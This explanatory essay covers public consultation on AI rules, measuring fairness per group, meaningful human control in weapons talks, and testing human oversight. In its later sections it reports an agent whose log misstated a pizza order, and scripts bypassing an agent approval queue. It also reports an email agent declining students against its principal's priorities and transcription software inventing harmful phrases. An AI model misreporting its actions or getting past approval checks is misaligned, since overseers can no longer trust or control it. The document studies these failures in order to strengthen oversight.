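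Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

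To choose among the rest, software sorted the voters into groups with similar opinions, and two groups emerged. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 99% of one group and 50% of the other support scores only 0.50, so a large group can't get a statement adopted if a smaller group dislikes it. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

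Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well in language and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. This is some evidence that participation can reduce bias, though from only one pair of models and one test. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

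The participants had real power over a research model but less influence on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped Anthropic with the 2026 constitution, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Consulting experts can improve a text, but it does not replace asking the public.

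OpenAI tried another method in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

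The 80% partly depends on how OpenAI's model interpreted the Spec, which the participants never reviewed. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't checked the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure it made the changes they wanted.

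### Is consultation without power just for show?

Governments have used similar methods. Any California resident could answer a state questionnaire on AI and work between 7 May and 2 July 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Small online discussions followed. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* describes a lottery among participants who had expressed interest. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), the California Governor's Office promised groups that would reflect the state's workforce. A lottery among volunteers won't produce such groups unless the organisers also balance the draw by occupation.

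The state reported the results in October. Participants most wanted accountability from AI companies for the harm they cause, protection from AI's demands on resources, and rules on where people can safely use it. The recommendations will "help guide policy decisions", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), but almost any later policy would be consistent with that promise.

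| Exercise | Who took part | What they could influence | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA jury, 2018 | 25 to 29 paid jurors | Advice on automated decisions in general | Recommendations to institutions at large |
| Anthropic, published 2024 | 1,002 US adults | The principles for a research model | Training of that model; one principle used in a product |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changes to an existing Model Spec | An internal review chose among proposals |
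| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident, then smaller groups | State policy on AI and work | A report to policymakers |

Critics call this kind of consultation *participation-washing*, a term *The Right to AI* (2025) uses for cases where organisers invite people without giving them real decision-making power or following up. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) goes further, arguing that participation in AI governance has become very effective at recording what communities want "without allowing it to constrain institutional power". A long report of residents' comments may then help an agency defend a decision it had already made.

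Defenders have two good replies. First, people without final authority can still achieve a lot. *Participatory AI* cites a research project that built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with contributors who didn't need formal training. Second, a small panel, such as 29 unelected jurors, shouldn't always have the last word. *The Right to AI* accepts that hospitals and courts may need technical oversight and legal accountability that limit what participants decide. OpenAI also pointed out that people who judge one answer at a time don't consider whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation.

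The second reply justifies rejecting a recommendation, but not ignoring it. An organiser can keep the final decision and still have to explain every refusal. California's bill AB 2103 has a version of this, according to an analysis by the California Legislature: the state would report each year on what had happened to the previous year's recommendations. It would also bar outside funders from choosing topics or taking part in deliberation. A city council that wants software to screen benefit claims could write a stricter requirement:

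Before inviting bids, the council draws 24 residents by lottery, at least eight of whom have claimed benefits in the past three years. They hear from witnesses whom no bidder has chosen. Within 60 days of their report, the chief executive publishes a decision on every recommendation, with reasons for each refusal. The council accepts no bid until all these decisions and reasons are published.

The residents couldn't veto the software, but anyone could compare their report with the chief executive's list and find a missing answer.

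Some proposals would take the organising away from companies. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent UK assembly and cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing a harmless question, but nobody would have to carry out the assembly's decisions unless governments agreed to beforehand.

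### Measuring performance for each group

Participants can point out a problem that developers overlooked, but they can't establish how common it is. People in the RSA's jury and its workshops on facial recognition understood this and argued that checking the training data for bias was only one step, and that someone also had to evaluate the effects on different groups. The RSA reported that 91% of the matches made by South Wales Police's system were wrong, with more than 2,400 false matches in 15 deployments. This overall figure doesn't show whether the system wrongly matched black people more often than white people.

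*Disaggregated evaluation* measures a system's performance separately for each group. The evaluator chooses the groups and the measure before seeing any results, collects enough cases from each group, and publishes the error rate and number of cases for each. Testimony can help the evaluator choose the groups. For example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports evidence that software for profiling prisoners in the UK disproportionately affects people from ethnic minorities.

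The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the programs were right in 88% to 94% of cases, but their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Reporting results only by gender or only by skin tone would have hidden part of this gap, so an evaluator should also check combinations of groups.

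Those figures are now out of date, partly because of the study itself. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for this group. Publishing results by name seems to have put pressure on the companies that *Gender Shades* had tested, but not on their competitors.

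Later audits found similar gaps in other kinds of AI:

- Speech: Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews. On average, the programs got 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
- Transcription: in *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and others found that OpenAI's Whisper had invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions. It did so more often for people who paused for longer, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence.
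- Medicine: Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate. They also suggested advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

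Companies have since replaced many of these models, so a buyer should repeat the tests on the version for sale. The medical study is the easiest to repeat, because the evaluator can write the patient descriptions instead of collecting sensitive facts about real people.

Other evaluations do need such facts, which conflicts with privacy. Partly for this reason, Huang and colleagues decided not to break down their participants' views by demographic group, although they thought the analysis could help ensure that marginalised people were adequately represented. One solution is to recruit paid volunteers for a test and use their details for nothing else. Leaving the data out protects privacy, but then nobody will notice if the system fails one group.

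### How many cases are enough

Suppose a hospital tests a program that reads skin photographs. The program makes 100 mistakes in 2,000 photographs of light skin and 3 in 60 photographs of dark skin. Both error rates are 5%, and the supplier says the program works equally well for everyone.

The test doesn't support that claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 6% with 2,000 cases, but from about 2% to 14% with 60. The program's error rate could therefore be more than twice as high for patients with dark skin. Even if its true error rate for them were 10%, it would make three or fewer mistakes in 60 photographs about one time in seven.

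A small sample can also make a fair system look unfair. If the program had made six mistakes in the 60 photographs instead of three, its observed error rate would have been twice as high for dark skin, but the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, the hospital needs about 430 photographs from each group.

The problem is worse for combinations of characteristics. If the 60 photographs include 20 of women over 70, one mistake changes the error rate for those women by five percentage points. An evaluator who can't find more cases should report the interval and describe the result as unknown.

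The hospital can deal with this by applying its threshold to the top of the interval instead of the observed rate. For each group, it might require the upper end of the 95% interval to be no higher than 7%. The program passes for light skin, at about 6%, but fails for dark skin. With only 60 photographs of dark skin, it could pass only by making no mistakes. With about 630 and the same 5% error rate, it would pass. This gives a supplier a reason to collect more photographs of dark skin, whereas a threshold for the observed rate would reward it for testing on as few as possible.

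The hospital should set a limit for each group and a maximum gap between groups. If it limited only the gap, a supplier could comply by making the program worse for patients with light skin.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with plenty of cases, a system can be equal on one measure and unequal on another. For example, a program might screen two groups of 1,000 people each for a disease that 500 people have in group A and 200 have in group B. The program catches 80% of the ill people in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group really are ill. By both measures, it treats the groups equally.

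But in group A it flags 500 people, of whom 100 are healthy, so 20% of the group's 500 healthy members get a false alarm. In group B it flags 200 people, of whom 40 are healthy, so 5% of the group's 800 healthy members get one. A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to be sent for an unnecessary biopsy as a healthy person in group B.

The arithmetic leaves no way round this. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, the false alarm rate equals

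p / (1 − p) × (share of flags that are wrong ÷ share of flags that are right) × (share of ill people caught)

The last two terms are the same for both groups, so the false alarm rates must differ whenever *p* does, unless the program makes no false alarms or catches nobody. The supplier could raise group B's rate to 20%, but half of the people it flagged there would then be healthy. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova worked out this relationship for software that predicts reoffending.

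A requirement that a system be "fair to all groups" therefore lets the supplier pick whichever measure looks best. The hospital has to name the measure in advance, based on which mistake does more harm. It might insist on equal false alarm rates if the follow-up is a risky operation, but equal rates of missed cases matter more if the disease kills quickly without treatment. Patients from both groups should help make that choice, since they will suffer the unnecessary operations or the untreated disease.

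## What meaningful human control means

People have *meaningful human control* of a system when their control is effective and informed enough for them to be responsible for what it does. A hospital that chooses which mistakes a diagnostic program may make has some control over it, but its staff may not understand the program or be able to stop it. DeepMind wrote in its 2017 launch post that all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control. The term came from a much narrower debate about weapons that choose their own targets.

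### From a single attack to all software

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The group wanted people to have meaningful control over every individual attack. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on autonomy in weapons.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, set out three components in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank:

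- The people operating a weapon make informed, conscious decisions about using it.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon and operators have had proper training, so that the control works in practice.

A soldier who fires whenever a light comes on would fail the first two, even though a human being pressed the button.

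These components are harder to apply to general software than to a military attack, which has a commander, a target and an end. International humanitarian law also settles many of the reasons that should guide an attack, such as the commander's duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day has no commander. The user types the question, the company running the service writes the chatbot's instructions, and the developer trained the model, so each controls part of the result. They may want different things, and no single body of law ranks their wishes.

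The number of decisions matters too. An officer may have ten minutes to consider a missile strike, but nobody can review every message a spam filter blocks. If DeepMind's premise required a person to approve each output, it would rule out most useful software. The premise therefore needs an account of control without such approval, and the launch post didn't include one.

### Tracking and tracing

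Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published an influential account of meaningful human control in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's older theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase isn't responsible, because no reason could have stopped them.

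Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory to systems made up of people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate the two conditions that such a system must meet:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do, so that others can rightly hold that person responsible.

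*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A delivery robot that waits ten seconds at every kerb doesn't track pedestrians' safety, even if it has never hit anyone, because it would still set off with a child in the way.

A land mine can meet the tracing condition, because the soldier who buries it knows how it works and what it does to a person, and can answer for putting it there. But it can still fail the tracking condition, because it explodes whether an enemy soldier or a child steps on it.

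The reverse could happen with a ship's missile-defence system that learned its task from recordings of past attacks. Suppose it fires at incoming missiles and holds fire when an airliner is near, as its commanders want. Its officers believe it recognises airliners by their radio signals, but it has learned to use some other clue, and even its engineers don't know which. The system has tracked the right reasons so far, but nobody understands it well enough to foresee when it will stop.

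Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so both can apply to a spam filter. Approval also doesn't guarantee that either is met, because a supervisor may approve everything without understanding any of it. This is especially likely because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

The theory leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Herman Veluwenkamp, another philosopher, argues that they must be reasons that count whether or not the person in charge cares about them. Otherwise a drone that carried out a warlord's wish to kill villagers would meet the tracking condition. But he also sees a difficulty with this answer, because the reason not to kill villagers applies to everyone, so a drone's response to it doesn't identify who is responsible for the drone.

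### Four properties for designers

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" into a system without more detailed guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have.

One of their two examples is a hypothetical hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions, and a program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The program was trained on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists the applicants who meet it. Neither the applicants nor the employer learns how the program calculated the scores.

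| Property | What the designer has to do | What could go wrong in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Define where the system may act and which values it must respect, then build in limits | Nobody asks whether software should judge applicants' faces |
| Compatible understanding | Decide what people and the system need to know about each other and the task | The employer and the program mean different things by "creative" |
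| Ability and authority that match responsibility | Give the responsible people the skill, time and power to intervene | A manager signs off the list without assessing anyone |
| Links between the system's actions and people's decisions | Record who decided what, and make sure they know they are responsible | Nobody can find out who chose the training data |

The first property extends an idea from car engineering, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues broaden it to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For instance, a hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. Designers can enforce physical limits with methods from aviation, such as software that stops a pilot from steering an aircraft beyond its safe range.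 Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them, and one possible conclusion is that nobody should use AI for a given task at all.

For the second property, designers also have to check their assumptions about people. A car is dangerous if its designers assume that the driver is in control while the driver assumes that the car is.

The third property has a simple formula, which the group takes from earlier work on human-machine systems:

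ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver may have full authority to take over from an automated car, but if the car sounds its alarm a second before a crash, the driver cannot prevent the crash, and blaming the driver would break this rule. A company also breaks the rule by putting an employee "in the loop" mainly to take the blame.

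Under the fourth property, people who make a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. The group admits that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

Only this last property comes close to a requirement. An auditor could pick 20 rejected applicants and give the employer one working day to identify who set the pass mark and who approved the training data in each case. The group says that checking the first property requires deliberation and can't yield a simple yes or no. The group developed this checklist of four properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated it with invented cases, so its effect on real accidents or unfair decisions remains to be shown.

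### Agents that act over many steps

The hiring program makes one kind of decision, at a point where a manager could step in. An AI *agent* pursues a goal over many steps, planning and using tools without asking permission each time.

Liu and Xu would match human control to the risk of the task. AI could decide alone on routine matters such as basic customer support. In content moderation, it could make proposals under human supervision, and in surgery or the use of weapons, it would only support the person who decides. This approach works well for separate decisions but less well for an agent, because many low-risk actions can add up to serious harm.

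Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It deals with dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings when the calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists have booked. The head considers mentoring a duty and would have objected to the pattern, though not to any single refusal. The agent would save her no time if she approved every message herself, and if she only reviewed the totals afterwards, the students would already have missed their meetings.

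Baum and colleagues describe what went wrong using a distinction that Santoni de Sio later drew with Giulio Mecacci. The agent tracked *proximal* reasons, which are close to a single action, such as the fact that Tuesday at three is taken. It missed the *distal* reasons, which are the plans, values and duties behind many actions.

Their remedy is for the head to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which she might fill in like this:

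- Purposes: keep the calendar workable, and put students ahead of journalists.
- Limits on authority: never forward an unpublished manuscript.
- Considerations for unclear cases: confidentiality and the group's good name.
- Triggers for handing back control: after refusing three students in a week, stop and ask.

She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round. The triggers bring her back in while the agent is working, so the agenda adds to monitoring without replacing it. The agenda also has to constrain the agent in practice. Baum and colleagues list three ways to do this: training the agent to respond to the agenda, building limits into the agent's software, and imposing limits from outside. An outside limit, such as denying the agent access to the manuscripts folder, is usually the easiest to check.

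The agenda also addresses Veluwenkamp's difficulty. The head has the duty to mentor because she supervises these students, so an agent that tracks that duty is tracking the reasons of an identifiable person. Baum and colleagues conclude that the head must answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability. Someone who buys an agent can't see how its developer trained it, and may write a clear agenda that the agent misreads. Having to explain an outcome is a lighter burden than being blamed for it, and Baum and colleagues do distinguish failures to specify the agenda from failures to translate it, comply with it or inspect the results. But a developer could still use the idea to shift responsibility onto customers, so a contract should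 list which of these failures the developer answers for.

### How states tried to write it down

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts held 30 days of formal meetings on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

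The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems), doesn't contain the phrase "meaningful human control". It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists five measures by which states should ensure it:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it undertakes by itself.
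- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including by learning as it goes.
- People can deactivate it in good time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Under these measures, as in Baum and colleagues' agenda, people set the limits before the system acts. The measures are far more concrete than the phrase they explain, but the draft gives no numbers, so a drone allowed to hunt for ten minutes and one allowed to hunt for ten days could both have a limited "duration". The draft also uses "should", which is weaker than "must".

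The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had also moved the draft's phrase about judgement and control from the existing obligations of humanitarian law to the obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The placement matters because a state that already has to keep human control can't treat it as a new concession.

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that delegations went through the draft in Geneva from 2 to 6 March. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that understanding a weapon's effects also depends on its predictability, reliability and traceability. The December draft used none of these words. The July 2026 draft included all three, along with "explainability", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW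 Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged states to keep them.

The ICRC also regretted that the July draft dropped a restriction found in earlier drafts, which had limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Without it, an army could send a weapon after a civilian bus that had been carrying troops, and the bus might be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon struck. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, because it doubted that such weapons could reliably spare the wounded or those surrendering.

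### The September report and the November conference

States disputed the wording until the last evening. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation says that "predictable" and "explainable" were difficult because they have separate technical meanings, though it thought a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. That is a good reason to define the words, but the group removed them. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The text also lost its references to ethical considerations and to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

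These cuts weaken the idea of control. An officer can set a time limit and a perimeter for an unpredictable weapon, but can't foresee what it will do inside them. Explainability and traceability would also have helped an investigator find out who was responsible, which is the purpose of the tracing condition.

The central phrase also changed, to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this wording because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Another United Nations transcript shows that on the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). In Türkiye's view, they also did not require constant direct control over a weapon.

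The Chair then stopped the clock so that the talks could run past their deadline, and the group adopted the report by consensus that night. Human Rights Watch places the adoption in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The version to cite is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as the final report. The drafts of 7 July and 3 September are still online beside it.

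Governments described the result very differently at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Chair called it "a monumental result" and said the report required control and human judgment and specified how people exercise them. Russia agreed that human control was important but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Austria welcomed the common ground but found the report "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

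Support for a treaty was growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 after the September session. By the Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the campaigners' count in Jurist.

The conference decides by consensus, and on 21 November it failed to agree on treaty negotiations because the United States, Russia and other major military powers objected. Instead it gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Only after that will states decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful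 human control".

### Does vagueness help?

Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control still has no agreed definition, but they think it gives supporters and critics of autonomous technology a common position. On this view, a vague term is useful because states can agree on the goal first and work out the details later. The opposing view is that a term vague enough for all sides to accept may not oblige any of them to do anything.

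The UN talks are some evidence for the first view. Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Austria all joined the consensus in September, which they could hardly have done if the text had set a minimum time for a person to consider each target. By the end of 2025, the talks had also turned a broad idea about control into a list of measures that a military lawyer could use, and the Chair's account suggests that some of them remained in the final report.

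But the drafts did not become steadily more precise, as they should have if vagueness were only a stage on the way to precision. The group added predictability and explainability between December and July, then removed them in September. The remaining phrase is compatible with opposite policies, since Austria can cite it as a basis for a treaty and Russia can cite it without changing any of its weapons. The Chair had anticipated this problem in 2025, when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect, and exercised before a weapon selects its target. If it can, a commander who switches on a weapon and leaves might claim to be in control.

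Liu and Xu report that the United States objected to "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. But the Pentagon's own directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no clearer. On 1 September, campaigners in Geneva held a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The vague phrase helped to keep states negotiating, but only the measures attached to it could change how an army uses a weapon. The second view is therefore closer to the truth for any text that has the phrase without the measures, as DeepMind's premise does. DeepMind had less excuse than the diplomats, since a company doesn't need Russia's consent to define control over its own products.

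A company could start by borrowing the December measures. For an agent that pays invoices, the types of targets become approved suppliers, the area becomes a bank account, and the number of engagements becomes a number of payments:

The finance director authorises the agent for one week at a time. It can make up to 40 payments a week, totalling no more than £20,000, from one account and only to suppliers on a list that staff maintain. The agent cannot change the list or the limits. Any member of the finance team can stop it within one minute. Every quarter, an outside auditor compares the payment log with these limits. After a breach, the agent stays off until the finance director has explained the cause to the board.

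These limits cap what the agent can lose in a week, but they don't ensure that it responds to the right reasons. It could still pay a forged invoice from a listed supplier, so the company should also test the agent on forged invoices before connecting it to the bank.

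## Testing whether a person can control the system

A cap on payments works without supervision, but many systems depend on a person to notice and correct mistakes. *Human oversight* means the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, appointing a reviewer doesn't by itself show that a company's oversight works.

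Suppose a council uses software to decide benefit claims, and caseworkers review each decision before the council pays anyone. The council can find out how much control the caseworkers have by adding some wrong decisions to the ones they review and counting how many they correct.

### Five conditions and a measurement for each

*Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019) lists time, knowledge and skill as the conditions for overriding a system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds that the person must be able to change what the system does next. This requires both permission to intervene and a mechanism that works, so the council has five things to check.

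| Condition | Measurement | How it could fail at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of planted errors that caseworkers catch | They see only the software's summary, which repeats its mistake |
| Skill | Share of correct decisions that they wrongly override | They misunderstand the rules on savings |
| Time | Time needed to intervene, against time available | A check takes 15 minutes and the payment leaves after ten |
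| Authority | Share of justified overrides that managers let stand | A manager reverses them to meet a target |
| A working means to intervene | Stop drills | The button freezes the screen, but payments continue |

The first two measurements overlap, because a caseworker can miss an error through lack of information or skill. The council can separate the causes by giving the same screens to an expert. If the expert misses the errors too, the council should fix the screens before it retrains anyone.

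The York post recommends that reviewers have sources of information independent of the system, since otherwise they may just click "OK". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A participant asked an AI agent to order a pizza and then added two side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket on the restaurant's website held only two.

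The test should measure the time from when a decision appears to when an override takes effect. The slowest cases matter more than the average. If payments go out after ten minutes and one check in ten takes longer, the council has no control over a tenth of its payments.

It is easy to give staff the authority on paper to override a system, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the condition that using it must not harm their careers where managers measure them by throughput. A caseworker with a target of 60 claims a day loses time with every override, so the council should look at what happened to the people who overrode most often and to their decisions.

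Only a stop drill can show whether the means of intervention works. Jarmak audited an approval queue that was supposed to hold an AI agent's actions until a person approved them, and found that missing components let scripts bypass it. Another of Jarmak's safeguards stopped working whenever a particular program was missing from the computer. A drill should therefore include rejecting an action, cancelling one halfway and letting an approval expire, each time with a check that the action didn't happen by some other route. The council should use dummy payments so that a failed drill doesn't cost anybody money.

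A few successful drills are weak evidence that a person can control the system. If 20 out of 20 drills succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends to about 16%.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. Stock markets, an example from the York post, automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Other systems can't safely stop at once. A driverless car has to reach the side of the road first, and a ship may need days to reach port. People control such systems mainly by deciding whether to deploy them, and the tests have to show that the automatic shutdown works.

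### When a reviewer makes things worse

Three numbers determine whether the caseworkers reduce the number of wrong decisions. Let *p* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the caseworkers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override. The final error rate is then

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the errors the caseworkers miss, and the second is the errors they add. Suppose *p* is 2%, *h* is 60% and *f* is 3%. In 10,000 claims, the software makes 200 errors, and the caseworkers correct 120 of them and miss 80. But they also wrongly change 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294 errors. The council ends up with 374 wrong decisions, or 3.7%, nearly twice as many as with no reviewers.

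The caseworkers reduce errors only if *f* is below *ph* / (1 − *p*), which here is about 1.2%. The limit depends heavily on how good the software is:

| Software's error rate | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides, if reviewers catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% |

The same caseworkers could therefore be useful when the council buys the software and harmful two years later, after the supplier has improved it. The council should repeat the test after every major update.

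The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A family that wrongly loses its housing benefit may be evicted, while a wrong override in a claimant's favour might cost the council £50. In the example, the caseworkers remove 120 errors and add 294, so their review is still worthwhile if each error they remove would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as each one they add. The council could also lower *f* by letting caseworkers refer a doubtful decision to a colleague instead of changing it themselves. A mistaken referral takes time but doesn't produce a wrong decision.

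The council has to estimate *h* and *f* from a sample. If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *h* runs from about 50% to 69%. The limit on *f* then lies between about 1.0% and 1.4%, so a council that measures *f* at 1.2% can't tell whether its caseworkers help.

If the tester plants errors in half the cases, caseworkers will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would on an ordinary day. Planting errors at the software's real rate, one in 50, avoids this, but 100 errors then require 5,000 cases. The other 4,900 cases give a fairly precise estimate of *f*. If caseworkers wrongly overrode 40 of them, the estimate would range from 0.6% to 1.1%. The tester should model the planted errors on real ones, for instance from past complaints. Even then, the test can't show how caseworkers would handle a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

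### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It lowers *h*, and testers can measure it by letting people form their own judgment before they see the machine's.

In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments with advice, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of these cases the change corrected a mistake, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments with advice, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these wrong changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

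Another pathology trial had a much lower figure. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 observations, or 0.6%, and that improvements were more common. The two percentages are hard to compare because both count all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so each depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. A better measure of oversight is the share of the system's wrong outputs that people accept.

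Explanations, a popular remedy, don't reliably stop people from following a system's wrong outputs. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong outputs when checking was easier or a mistake had worse consequences for them. Explanations helped only when they changed the balance between the effort of checking and the consequences of a mistake. A caseworker who can open the claimant's bank statement with one click is therefore better protected against wrong outputs than one who gets a paragraph of reasons.

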